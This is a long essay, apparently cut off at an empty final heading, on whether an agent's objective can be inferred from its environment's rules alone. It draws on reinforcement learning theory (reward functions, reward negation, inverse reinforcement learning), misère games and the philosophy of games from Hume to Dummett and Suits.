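# Whether an agent's objective can be inferred from the rules of its environment alone

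## What counts as a rule and what counts as an objective

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an environment is whatever an agent acts in, such as a board game, a market or a warehouse floor. Its rules determine which actions the agent can take and what happens after each one. An objective makes some of those results better than others. For example, a chess player who wants to win and one who wants to lose quickly have different objectives, but they play by the same rules.

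People often infer a purpose from a setting. Most people who come across a maze, for example, assume that the point is to get out. The question is whether someone who knew every rule of an environment, and nothing else about it, could work out what an agent there is for, what it is trying to do, or what it ought to do. Some of the disagreement is about words, because "the rules" sometimes includes the winning condition and sometimes doesn't. The rest is substantive, and is easier to see once the term is defined.

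### The Markov decision process

The Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It is the usual model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives a recent textbook statement of it, with these parts:

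- a set of states, where a state is a snapshot of everything the agent needs to know in order to choose;
- a set of actions;
- the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, r(s, a), which is the number of points that the agent receives on average for taking action a in state s.

The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption about the dynamics, that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many tasks also come in episodes, such as single plays of a game, and their models need a condition for when an episode ends. The states, actions, dynamics and any end condition make up the rules. The reward function is an objective in numerical form.

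Two more terms describe what an agent does with all this. A policy assigns to each state the action to take there, or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

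A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3. Its two actions, left and right, each move it one cell in that direction, except that a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The episode ends after ten steps. Those are all the rules. In one version, the left corridor, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it finishes in cell 1 and nothing for any other step. In the other version, the right corridor, the rewarded cell is cell 5 instead.

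An agent that always goes left reaches cell 1 on its second step and stays there. Over ten moves, it collects nine points in the left corridor (about 5.5 with a discount factor of 0.9) and none in the right corridor. The two corridors have the same cells, moves, walls and episode length. They are paired environments, which share every rule but have different objectives, and the argument that rules do not determine the objective starts from pairs like this one.

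Reward is only one way to write down an objective. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) start with a more general one, a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between gambles over histories. They find five conditions that determine when a reward function can represent such a preference. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice under risk, which require, among other things, that the preference covers every pair of options and contains no cycles. The fifth concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap in preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step, but may not change the gap in any other way.

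An agent that wants to touch both ends of the corridor breaks the fifth condition. It fails if its history includes cell 5 but not cell 1, and it fails equally if it never leaves the middle. Adding a visit to cell 1 at the start of each history turns the first into a success but leaves the second a failure, so the agent no longer values the two equally. The standard repair is to expand the state to record which ends the agent has visited, after which an ordinary reward function is enough. But this changes the rules to suit the objective, which suggests that people sometimes choose a model's states with a purpose in mind.

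Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward function. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that someone who thinks happiness and justice are incomparable does not rank some pairs of options, so their preferences fail the first axiom. A result about reward functions therefore may not apply to every objective.

### Three questions that sound like one

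"What is this corridor for?" can be a question about its designer, about the agent inside it, or about what would be right.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to wait at the left end of a row of cells, where the charger is, and intends to reward it for doing so. She numbers the cells from the wrong side, so she places the reward at the right end by mistake. After training, the robot goes right every time. The engineer wanted it to go to the left end, but its behaviour suggests that its goal is to reach the right end. If the right end is a fire door, the robot ought not to stand there, regardless of what anyone wanted or what it learned.

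The reward function does not settle any of these three. A designer uses it to try to make the agent pursue what she wishes. As Santana describes it, the designer does not specify goals in the agent directly, but writes a reward function such that an agent that maximises it will bring about her goals. This can fail through a mistake like the engineer's slip with the numbering. It can also fail more subtly, as when a designer rewards a chess program for capturing pieces, hoping it will win, and the program captures pieces but loses.

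Bowling and colleagues draw part of the distinction by separating an agent's own "subjective goals" from the "objective goals" of a designer, who has a purpose in mind for a separate learning agent and sends it rewards accordingly. The word "objective" can mislead here, because a designer's goals are also preferences rather than impartial truths. Neither term covers what an agent ought to pursue.

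That last question is ambiguous in another way. Given the reward function of the left corridor, it follows by arithmetic from the rules and the reward together that an agent that wants a high return ought to go left. That arithmetic does not determine which reward function the agent ought to have. Anyone who claims to derive what an agent should do from its environment may have assumed an objective without noticing.

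Rules also matter much more to some of the three questions than to others. If a designer chose the rules, they may be evidence of what the designer wanted. They are weaker evidence of the agent's aims, since two agents with different aims can take the same path through the same corridor. It is doubtful that rules bear on the unconditional "ought" at all, and showing that they do would require a separate argument.

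### Where to draw the line

Inferring an objective from the rules assumes a distinction between the two, which different fields make differently. If the winning condition counts as a rule, the rules already contain the objective and there is nothing to infer.

In the standard picture in reinforcement learning texts, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a new state and a reward. Santana starts from p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the reward, and calls this whole function the "dynamics". Under this convention, the left and right corridors have different dynamics. The difference disappears when he sums over all possible rewards to get p(s′ | s, a), which is the same for both corridors. This narrower function is the relevant one here.

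Reward is counted as part of the environment for a practical reason. An agent that could set its own reward could give itself the maximum whatever it did, and would then have no task. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore where the agent's control ends, even when the circuit that computes the reward is inside the robot.

Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, put goals before dynamics. Their goals "make no reference to the environment"; a goal picks out desirable histories, and the environment only limits which histories can occur. They also notice that the standard phrase "received reward" doesn't specify who computes the reward. The agent could compute it from its observations, or an outside observer could supply it. Abel and colleagues complain more generally that the field has many agreed models of an environment but no agreed model of an agent. They do not say this is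 why reward is placed in the environment, but that would explain the choice, because a theory without a worked-out agent has nowhere else to put an objective.

Moving the reward function into or out of the environment changes no probability or return, but it does change the meaning of statements like "the environment determines the objective." That statement is true by definition if the environment includes the reward function, but otherwise it is a claim that needs support.

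Game theorists call a game with the players' preferences removed a game form. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defines it as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists its components as a set of possible outcomes, a number of players, and a set of strategies for each player. The game form links every combination of strategies to an outcome. For example, an electoral law determines who takes office given the ballots, but not whom anyone would prefer in office. The corridor without its reward is a game form with a single player.

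Gibbard's theorem depends on separating the rules of a game from the players' preferences. A dominant strategy serves a player at least as well as any alternative, no matter what the others do. Gibbard shows that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy for all possible utilities. The theorem compares many sets of preferences under the same game form, so the form must be able to stay fixed while the preferences vary. A description of moves and outcomes can therefore be complete enough for serious mathematics without including an objective, though this doesn't prove that real rules carry no trace of one.

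The Game Description Language falls between the two conventions. It is a formal language for describing games so that a program can play one that is new to it, as in the competition described in *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005). In *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, Thielscher (2010) counts the winning criteria as part of a complete game description and says that a player needs to know only the rules, so on his usage the rules include the objective. But the language has a separate keyword for each part: "legal" for permitted moves, "next" for their effects, "terminal" for positions that end the game, and "goal" for the points each player gets.

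His example of a complete description is a small card game. A dealer gives each of two players one card out of eight, from seven up to ace, and each player then goes all-in or folds. If both go all-in, the player with the higher card gets 100 points and the other gets none. If only one does, that player gets 75 and the other 25. If both fold, each gets 50. Only the goal clauses, which set these scores, use the ranking of the cards. The clauses about dealing, betting and what the players see don't depend on it. Someone who had every clause except the goal clauses would know how to play a hand but couldn't tell a good card from a bad one.

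Schiffel and Thielscher's *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language* builds this separation into its definition of an environment, which has six components: the agents, the initial state, the terminal states, the legal actions, the update from one state to the next, and a goal relation that assigns points. Its example is a chase on a five-by-five grid, where two guards try to catch a third agent before it leaves through one of three exits. The guards get 100 points each for a capture, and the third agent gets 100 for an escape. Suppose someone changes only the goal relation, so that the third agent gets its 100 points for being caught. The legal moves, their consequences and the positions that end the game stay the same, but all three agents now want the same outcome.

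The chase stops at a capture or an escape, and an observer might well take those stopping points as a clue to what the players are after. The corridor offers no such clue because it stops after ten steps. One can fairly ask whether such clues amount to an objective, but only after setting the goal relation aside.

The useful definition of "rules" is narrow. It covers the states, the available actions, what follows from each action, and when an episode ends, but not points, prizes or a winning condition. The list has to be complete within its world, as it is in "logical chess", a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's *Logical game* in which the rules of chess are the only laws of physics and nobody can bribe an opponent.

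People still disagree, even on that narrow sense. Sceptics hold that the rules leave the objective open, because the same rules fit two or more incompatible objectives. Those who start from games reply that a game's aim is part of what makes it that game, so nobody understands the rules of chess without understanding checkmate. Others argue that people build environments for reasons that the layout can reveal. Research on intrinsic motivation, in which an agent computes a reward from its own experience or options, offers grounds for thinking that dynamics alone can supply an objective. A more modest proposal is that whatever helps with most objectives, such as keeping one's options open, can serve as an objective when nobody has specified another.

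## The case that rules leave the objective open

Suppose someone is given all the rules of the corridor and has to name the rewarded cell. The left and right corridors have the same rules, so the person must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for at least one of them, because their rewarded cells differ.

The general argument has three steps:

1. A procedure that reads only the rules gives the same answer for any two environments with the same rules.
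2. Some paired environments have objectives that conflict, so no single answer is right for both.
3. The procedure is therefore wrong about at least one environment in every such pair.

Step 1 holds for any procedure, however intelligent, since the same input gives the same output. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because a procedure that names cell 1 with probability p does so in both corridors. It is therefore right with probability p in the left corridor and at most 1 − p in the right, and these can't both be above a half. A procedure could answer "cell 1 or cell 5" and be wrong about neither corridor, but to give that answer is to accept that the rules don't determine which cell is the objective.

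Step 2 is a claim that some pairs exist, so one example is enough to establish it. But the objectives in that example must conflict in a way that matters to the agent. In a corridor with a single cell, every policy has the same result, so it makes no difference which objective the agent has.

### What it costs not to know the objective

A goal-blind policy is one that is fixed without any information about which objective is in force. How badly such a policy does is easiest to calculate when the two objectives are exact opposites. Take any set of rules and any reward function R, and pair it with −R, which turns every point gained into a point lost. The policy acts the same way in both environments and the dynamics are the same, so every history has the same probability in both. Within each history, the return under −R is the return under R with its sign changed:

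−R₁ − γR₂ − γ²R₃ − … = −(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

Write V(π, R) for the expected return of policy π under R. Averaging over histories gives

V(π, R) + V(π, −R) = 0.

So every goal-blind policy averages zero over the pair, whether it is ingenious or random.

An agent that knows the objective does better. Let M be the highest expected return any policy can get under R, and m the lowest. The informed agent gets M under R and −m under −R, an average of (M − m)/2. In the corridor, let R pay one point for each step that finishes in cell 1, so that −R charges one point for it. A policy of always going left gets 9 under R and −9 under −R, an average of 0. An agent that knows which reward applies goes left under R and stays out of cell 1 under −R, for returns of 9 and 0. Knowing the objective therefore raises the average return from 0 to 4.5.

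In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021), Alexander and Hutter prove the same identity for a much wider class of environments, in which what happens next may depend on the whole history. They apply it to Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected total reward across all computable environments whose totals stay within fixed bounds, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. If each environment has the same weight as the version with rewards and punishments swapped, an agent that ignores its rewards, for example by repeating one action forever, scores zero because its expected totals in the two versions cancel. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds a converse. If a weighted measure of this kind gives zero to every agent whose behaviour would not change when rewards and punishments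 were swapped, then reversing how any agent responds to reward must reverse the sign of its score.

A bound also holds in the worst case, without averaging over the pair. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return. A goal-blind policy with return v under R has regret M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. In the corridor, this bound is 4.5. An agent can achieve a worst-case regret of exactly 4.5 by tossing a coin at the start to choose between always going left and always going right.

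*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound of this form for agents that do see a reward signal, but one that may be corrupted in any way. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the proof pairs each reward function R with 1 − R, and a policy's returns under the two add up to the number of steps. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. The robot could treat the shower reward as corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the cake reward might be the corrupt one, and the robot can't tell which without further information.

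Replacing −R with 1 − R adds one point to every step. This doesn't affect the best policy if every episode has the same length, but it can change the best policy if the agent can end the episode. Alexander and Hutter illustrate this with a slot machine. A player should keep playing if the machine always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should walk away at once if it always pays between −1 and 0. Similarly, in a maze where the episode ends at the exit, an agent that receives −1 for every step should get out as fast as it can, while one that receives +1 should stay inside for as long as possible. The walls and the exit are identical in both cases, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether the agent should try to get out.

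The goal-blind policies tied exactly only because the objectives were opposites. The left and right corridors are not opposites, and across the two, always going left collects nine points in total, while stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 collects none. Some goal-blind policies can therefore do better than others across a range of objectives, and the proposal that an agent should keep its options open starts from this fact.

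### Games with two winning conditions

People do play games to lose, so objectives like −R are not only a mathematical device. In combinatorial game theory, the player who moves last wins under the normal play convention and loses under the misère play convention. The word "misère" comes from card games, where a player who bids misère commits to winning no tricks.

In one game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a single pile, and the game ends when the pile is empty. A person can work out the winning moves by hand, starting from the smallest pile.

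Under normal play, a player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces three must leave one or two, and loses to good play. A player who faces four or five can therefore win by leaving three, and a player who faces six loses to good play, since any move leaves four or five.

Under misère play, a player who faces a single counter must take it and loses. The winning move from two or three counters is to leave one. A player who faces four must leave two or three, and loses. The winning move from five or six is to leave four.

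| Counters in the pile | Winning move, normal play | Winning move, misère play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | none |
| 2 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 3 | none | take 2 |
| 4 | take 1 | none |
| 5 | take 2 | take 1 |
| 6 | none | take 2 |

The player to move is in a losing position when the pile has 3, 6, 9 and so on counters under normal play, and 1, 4, 7 and so on under misère play. With five counters, for example, the right move is to take two under normal play and one under misère play. No move wins in both versions, whatever the size of the pile, because a winning move must leave a multiple of three under normal play and one more than a multiple of three under misère play.

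The sum-to-zero result applies here provided that the opponent plays the same way in both versions. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, any fixed strategy's two results then add up to zero, because the same moves always leave the same player moving last. If the opponent knows the winning condition and plays to it, their moves differ between the versions, and goal-blind strategies no longer all have the same total. With four counters, taking two loses both versions to a good opponent, while taking one at least allows a win under normal play. But there is no pile from which a goal-blind player can be sure of winning both versions.

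Not every game has such a complete clash. In Nim with several heaps, good play is the same under both conventions for most of the game. In wild tic-tac-toe, the conflict begins one move into the game. Players use the usual three-by-three grid but may place either an X or an O on each turn. Completing a line of three matching marks wins the ordinary version and loses the misère version.

In both versions the first player can safely open with an X in the centre. In the ordinary version, the first player then wins by force by answering each mark with the same mark in the opposite cell until there is a line to complete. If the opponent places an X, the first player completes a line through the centre by placing an X opposite it. If the opponent plays only Os, there will soon be two on one side of the board with a gap for a third.

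In the misère version, the first player can guarantee at least a draw by answering each move with the *other* mark in the opposite cell. Lines through the centre then always contain both an X and an O. The first player also can't be the first to complete a line along a side, because the opponent would already have completed the line on the opposite side.

Someone who knows the moves of wild tic-tac-toe but not its winning condition can open well, with an X in the center, and then not know how to continue. If the opponent replies with an X in a corner, the first player can end the game by placing an X in the opposite corner, but that move wins in one version of the game and loses in the other.

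Alexander and Hutter make a similar point about skill. Getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test is as hard as getting every question right, and one might reasonably assume that a person who got them all wrong meant to. Playing well for the opposite objective takes just as much understanding of the rules.

### A reward for every policy

The argument so far has used one rival objective at a time, but a rival can be constructed for any policy that assigns a single action to each state. The reward is 1 for taking the action the policy prescribes and 0 for taking any other. In an episode of fixed length, following the policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this construction as an example of a reward function that fits behaviour perfectly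 but explains nothing about it.

The argument needs a small correction if the agent can end the episode. Suppose the policy prescribes ending it at once. An agent that disobeys on the first step, then follows the policy for a long time elsewhere in the environment, might collect more reward. Giving a reward of −1 for each deviation from the policy and 0 for compliance fixes this, because then no policy can score above zero and the chosen policy always scores zero.

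Pacing between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor is optimal under a reward of this kind, even though it looks pointless. The rules alone therefore don't show that any policy fails to pursue a goal.

A constant reward goes to the other extreme and makes every policy optimal at once. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and their analysis shows why. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, that the process never ends and that γ is less than 1. Label the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under action 1, let Pₐ be the table under some other action a, and write the rewards of the states as a column R. Then the policy is optimal exactly when

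(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every other action a. Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is a list of how much each state is worth to an agent that follows the policy from there on. Multiplying the list by P₁ gives the average worth of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the average worth if the agent departs from it once. The condition is that no single departure leads anywhere better. If the reward is constant, all states are worth the same and the difference is zero for every action. The condition then holds whatever the policy is.

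In lecture slides, Martin calls constant reward a "degenerate solution" and adds that R and 5R explain the same behaviour. The ambiguity between R and 5R is harmless because, in the framework of Bowling and colleagues, the reward function for a given preference is unique except for multiplication by a positive number. R and 5R therefore express the same goal, but −R expresses a different one.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its behaviour as well as the rules of its environment. Someone who has only the rules has less information, so any ambiguity about the objective that remains after observing behaviour remains for them too.

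### Whether simplicity breaks the tie

A reward for following an arbitrary list of instructions is an odd objective, and one might dismiss it in favour of something simpler, as people routinely do when they infer scientific laws from limited data. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. One can then give a description of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

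This penalises long lists of instructions, but it doesn't reliably separate an objective from its opposite, because a program for −R needs only a program for R and an instruction to change the sign. The converse is also true, so the two lengths differ by at most a fixed amount. That amount could still matter, since a difference of one bit makes the odds two to one and eight bits makes them 256 to one. But the choice of programming language determines which program is shorter. "The player who moves last wins" and "the player who moves last loses" are about equally simple in English, and a programming language could have a built-in command for either.

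Alexander and Hutter modify the programming language so that every environment has a program of exactly the same length as one for its reversed twin. Every program begins with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, which fixes whether positive numbers are rewards or punishments. Alexander and Hutter consider this fairer than the usual convention that positive numbers are rewards, which they regard as a bias.

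Armstrong and Mindermann reach a related conclusion about a harder problem, inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. To account for people's systematic mistakes, they split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. A planner that tries to maximise R produces the same behaviour as the opposite planner applied to −R. The second description adds two changes of sign, which any reasonable language can express briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that "complexity fails to distinguish between a reasonable human reward function and its negative".

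They also admit that this depends on what counts as a reasonable language. One could devise a language in which the preferred description is the single character "0" and every alternative is extremely long. Explaining what would be wrong with such a language is an open problem, but anyone who used it to infer an objective would have built the answer into the language beforehand.

Simplicity has a worse problem when applied to rules alone. The simplest reward function is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Similarly, in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, one of the simplest descriptions that fit is zero reward combined with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. An inquirer who always prefers the simplest objective will therefore conclude that the corridor has none. They can avoid this by requiring the objective to rank some outcomes above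 others, but the rules contain no such requirement.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is without a further assumption. Simplicity was a modest candidate for that assumption, but it is too weak.

### What the rules do exclude

Rules do have some bearing on objectives. If the objective has to be a reward for each state, action or transition, the rules limit which tasks it can express. The main results are in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which considers several kinds of task. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies, which should all get the same return, higher than that of any other policy.

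*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an example with two states and two actions. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the agent may take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If some reward makes both of these policies optimal, and the agent passes through both states whatever it does, then both actions are optimal in each state. Using action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, although the task forbids it, so no reward function on these states and actions can express the task. Nor can a reward function express "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states record only the agent's position.

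Abel, Dabney and colleagues found that in nearly every setting they tested, some sets of acceptable policies had no reward function that expressed them. They sampled 200 random sets per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the smaller the share of sets that a reward function could express, though the researchers warn that such trends may not hold in other environments.

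A computer can efficiently determine whether a given task is expressible in a given environment. One method calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for rewards under which the acceptable policies all score equally and higher than these other policies. If there are none, the task is inexpressible. The answer depends on the environment's rules because they affect how often each policy visits each state.

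So a reader of the rules can eliminate some candidate objectives, provided that the objective must take this form. That doesn't help much to identify the actual objective. If a reward function expresses some ranking of policies, its negative expresses the reverse ranking, so whenever the rules exclude a ranking, they also exclude its reverse. The corridor's rules, for example, allow both the reward for cell 1 and the penalty for cell 1. By the construction above, every policy is still optimal under some reward function.

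The exclusions also depend on the format of the reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) extends the analysis to rewards that consist of several numbers instead of one, and shows that some reward of this kind can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by the behaviour it calls for. They point out that in one of the 2021 examples, an agent could achieve its goal only by experiencing outcomes that can't occur. If goals are instead defined as preferences between histories, an agent can want something that the rules make impossible.

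### Possible rivals and probable ones

The pair argument shows only that no procedure can correctly infer the objective from the rules alone in every environment. This is its most serious limitation, because a procedure could still be right about most environments anyone is likely to meet if one objective in each pair is much more common than the other.

The sum-to-zero result is no help here, because it gives R and −R equal weight. Let q be the probability that R is in force, and 1 − q the probability of −R. The expected return of a goal-blind policy is then

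qV(π, R) + (1 − q)V(π, −R) = (2q − 1)V(π, R).

When q is one half, this is zero for every policy. When q is larger, the best goal-blind policy is the best policy for R. If cell 1 of the corridor carries a reward nine times in ten and a penalty the rest of the time, an agent that always goes left averages 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points. An agent that is told the objective each time averages 8.1, only 0.9 points more.

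Equal weights are an assumption about which objectives to expect, just as unequal weights are, and neither follows from the rules. A sceptic might answer that a half is the only fair value of q when the rules are all one has. Alexander and Hutter defend equal weights on roughly these grounds, but they call the symmetry "natural and reasonable" and do not claim it is a law. They also point out that the cancellation fails when the weights differ. One could even choose a language in which every agent has a positive score, by giving enormous weight to an environment that gives every agent a point whatever it does.

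This objection does not affect the worst-case result, which does not use probabilities. A goal-blind agent in the corridor still risks a regret of at least 4.5 under one of the two objectives. How much that matters depends on how bad the unlikely case would be and whether there is any reason to think it unlikely.

Rules can often be evidence of an objective, but only to a reader who already knows something about games and the people who make them. Suppose someone finds instructions for a game in which players take counters from a single pile, and the last line, which says who wins, is torn off. They would probably do well to guess that the player who takes the last counter wins, since this convention, known as normal play, is more common than the reverse. A reader who had never come across a game would have the same instructions but no reason to think that taking the last counter wins rather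 than loses.

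## Whether the rules of a game contain its aim

Suppose the missing last line of those instructions is "The player who takes the last counter wins." This line specifies only which way of finishing is called winning. Most readers would say they now know what the players are trying to do, because they have learned from other games to assume that players try to win. Philosophers disagree about whether this assumption is part of the game or something that people bring to it.

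### What Hume's gap covers

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then move without warning to statements joined by "ought" and "ought not". He wanted them to explain the step, because he could not see how anyone could deduce an "ought" from an "is", which expresses an entirely different relation.

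The way chess pieces move likewise doesn't imply that White ought to protect her king. This conclusion does follow if White wants to win and people ought to take the means to what they want. The rules do contain a kind of "ought", since a bishop must stay on its diagonal. But Ferrero (2009) explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that such an "ought" holds only according to the norms of chess and binds only people who have a good enough reason to play.

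Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" separates the rules from what an agent should pursue, but not from what it does pursue. Whether a chess player is trying to give checkmate is a matter of fact. If trying to give checkmate were part of what it is to play chess, one could deduce her aim from the fact that she is playing, without any "ought". A sceptic who thinks the rules also leave open what an agent does pursue therefore needs another argument, and the best-known one is about chess.

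### Dummett's variant of chess

In *Truth*, published in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society* in 1959, Michael Dummett imagines someone describing a board game in purely formal terms. The description gives the starting position and the permitted moves, and the game ends when no permitted move remains. It also labels the final positions "win", "lose" and perhaps "draw". Dummett observes that unless readers rely on the ordinary meanings of those words, they will miss the vital point that a player's object is to win.

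Dummett imagines a variant of chess in which each player's object is to be checkmated. He says this would be an entirely different game with the same formal description as chess. The whole theory of chess would apply to both games, and the choice between them would affect only which theorems a player found interesting. Chess problemists already study some of the theorems that would interest players of the variant, since in a "selfmate" White forces Black to give checkmate. Dummett used the example to make a point about truth. He thought that someone who merely sorts statements into true and false similarly leaves out that people aim to make true ones.

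Misère play changes the rule that determines who wins, whereas Dummett's two games have the same final positions and labels and differ only in the players' attitude to the labels. A person could therefore have a complete scoring table and still not know the objective. For example, someone who had seen basketball but never golf would probably rank the players in reverse order if given a stack of golf scorecards.

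This also applies to the formal devices described earlier. A program that plays from the Game Description Language ranks 100 points above 0 because its programmers built it to. A reward function likewise expresses an objective only if more reward is taken to be better.

### The Dawkins question

Logicians have found the same omission in their own work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen define a logical game by a set of things to choose from, a function that fixes whose turn it is, and two sets of plays, one for each player's wins. The players are customarily called Abelard and Eloise. A strategy for Eloise is winning if every play in which she follows it is in her set.

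Suppose that Abelard names 0 or 1, Eloise hears him and then names 0 or 1, and her set contains the plays in which the two numbers match. Copying him is a winning strategy for her. This is a mathematical fact, and it would hold even if Eloise wanted to lose or wanted nothing. Hodges and Väänänen comment that the definition leaves out "probably the single most important feature of games", which is that people play them and aim to win.

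For most mathematical purposes the omission is harmless. In the game for the sentence "for every whole number there is a larger one", Abelard picks a number, Eloise answers with another, and she wins if hers is larger. She can always win by adding one, and for sentences of this kind she has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true. Logicians could define truth without the game, but they like the game because it gives Eloise a motive, which is to win.

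A player's motive explains something only if someone can say what she achieves by winning. Hodges and Väänänen call the question of what she achieves the Dawkins question, after Richard Dawkins, who asked in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) which actor should have the leading role in biologists' "metaphors of purpose".

In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka tried to ground the rules of logical games in everyday life by treating one player, Eloise, as oneself looking for an object, and the other, Abelard, as a hostile Nature that can't be relied on to present it. Hodges and Väänänen find this unconvincing because Nature's motives are irrelevant and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. They suggest that it may help more to think of a winning strategy as a kind of proof. Marion (2009), in *Why play logical games?*, finds difficulties in a similar attempt by Paul Lorenzen and proposes an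 account based on Michael Dummett's and Robert Brandom's theories of assertion.

Searching, proving and asserting are all things that people do outside the game. These logicians had the game's full definition but still had to look outside it to explain the point of winning, and they gave different explanations.

A technical remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives more support to the other side. A logical game needs no laws about legal moves, because a rule that anyone who breaks the law loses at once can replace them without affecting the winning strategies. This works only if the players want to win. If an illegal move counted the same as being checkmated, a player of Dummett's variant would open with one. So a description that turns every prohibition into a loss already assumes whether the players want to win or lose. Real rulebooks often do this with free kicks, penalty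 strokes and forfeits, none of which would deter a team that wanted to lose. Someone who recognises a penalty can infer from it what the players want, but needs to know that somebody put it there as a deterrent.

### Suits's definition of a game

Dummett's example is also awkward for the sceptic, because Dummett calls his variant an entirely different game from chess. If two different games have the same formal description, that description must leave out part of each game. The obvious candidate for the missing part is the aim, and on this view someone who knows only how the pieces move does not yet know chess.

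Bernard Suits worked out a definition along these lines in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The full version has four parts, with names taken from *ludus*, the Latin for game:

- a prelusory goal, which is a state of affairs that one can describe before the game exists, such as a ball in a hole;
- lusory means, which are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit;
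- constitutive rules, which prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, so that a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole by hand;
- a lusory attitude, which is the players' acceptance of the rules just because they make the activity possible.

There is a good argument that one can recognize rules as the rules of a game only with a goal already in mind. A means is efficient or inefficient only for some end. In golf, the ban on carrying the ball is an obstacle to someone who wants to get it in the hole, but not to someone who is out for a walk.

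This shows that nobody can understand golf without its goal, but not that the goal follows from the prohibitions. Suits lists the goal as a separate item, and "prelusory" means that it comes before the game. The prohibitions also fit more than one goal. If players were trying to keep the ball out of the hole for as long as possible, the efficient method would be to pick it up and keep it, so the ban on picking up the ball would be an obstacle to that goal too.

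Chess is a harder case, because its goal can't be fully described without its rules. Checkmate is a position in which the king is under attack and has no legal escape, and the rules determine which moves are legal. But the rules also define being checkmated, which is the goal in Dummett's variant, and stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but the king is not under attack. The rules define many conditions that someone could try to bring about, so identifying the goal requires a further statement.

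People disagree about whether a chess player has to aim at winning. Some people play for beauty and don't much mind losing, and parents lose to their children on purpose. Someone who arranges her pawns in a pretty pattern, with no thought of the result, may not be playing chess in the strict sense, but that only affects what we call her activity and doesn't give her an aim she didn't have. An observer who knew the rules and saw only legal moves would still have to find out whether she was playing in the strict sense.

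Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a similar case in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where two members of a tribe with no games sit down at a chessboard and go through the moves. Hubert Schwyzer held that concepts such as winning are "meta-institutional", roughly, that they lie beyond any particular practice and its rules. In *Meta meta institutional concepts*, a critical analysis of the idea, Feis notes that games with different rules share the concept of victory, and that people use the same word for winning at chess and at bridge. If so, a player can learn from the rules of chess at most what counts as winning at chess, and must have learned the idea of trying to win somewhere else.

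Nguyen (2019, *Philosophical Review*) gives game designers a larger role, in which they specify players' goals as well as their abilities. Players adopt these goals temporarily, often for the sake of the struggle rather than the result. One of his examples is Sign, a game based on the deaf children who invented their own sign language at a Nicaraguan school in the 1970s. It gives each player a backstory and an inner truth that they need to tell someone. The game's materials contain an aim because they state one, but a player has to be willing to adopt it and may want something else from the evening, such as good company.

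### Aims that belong to acting

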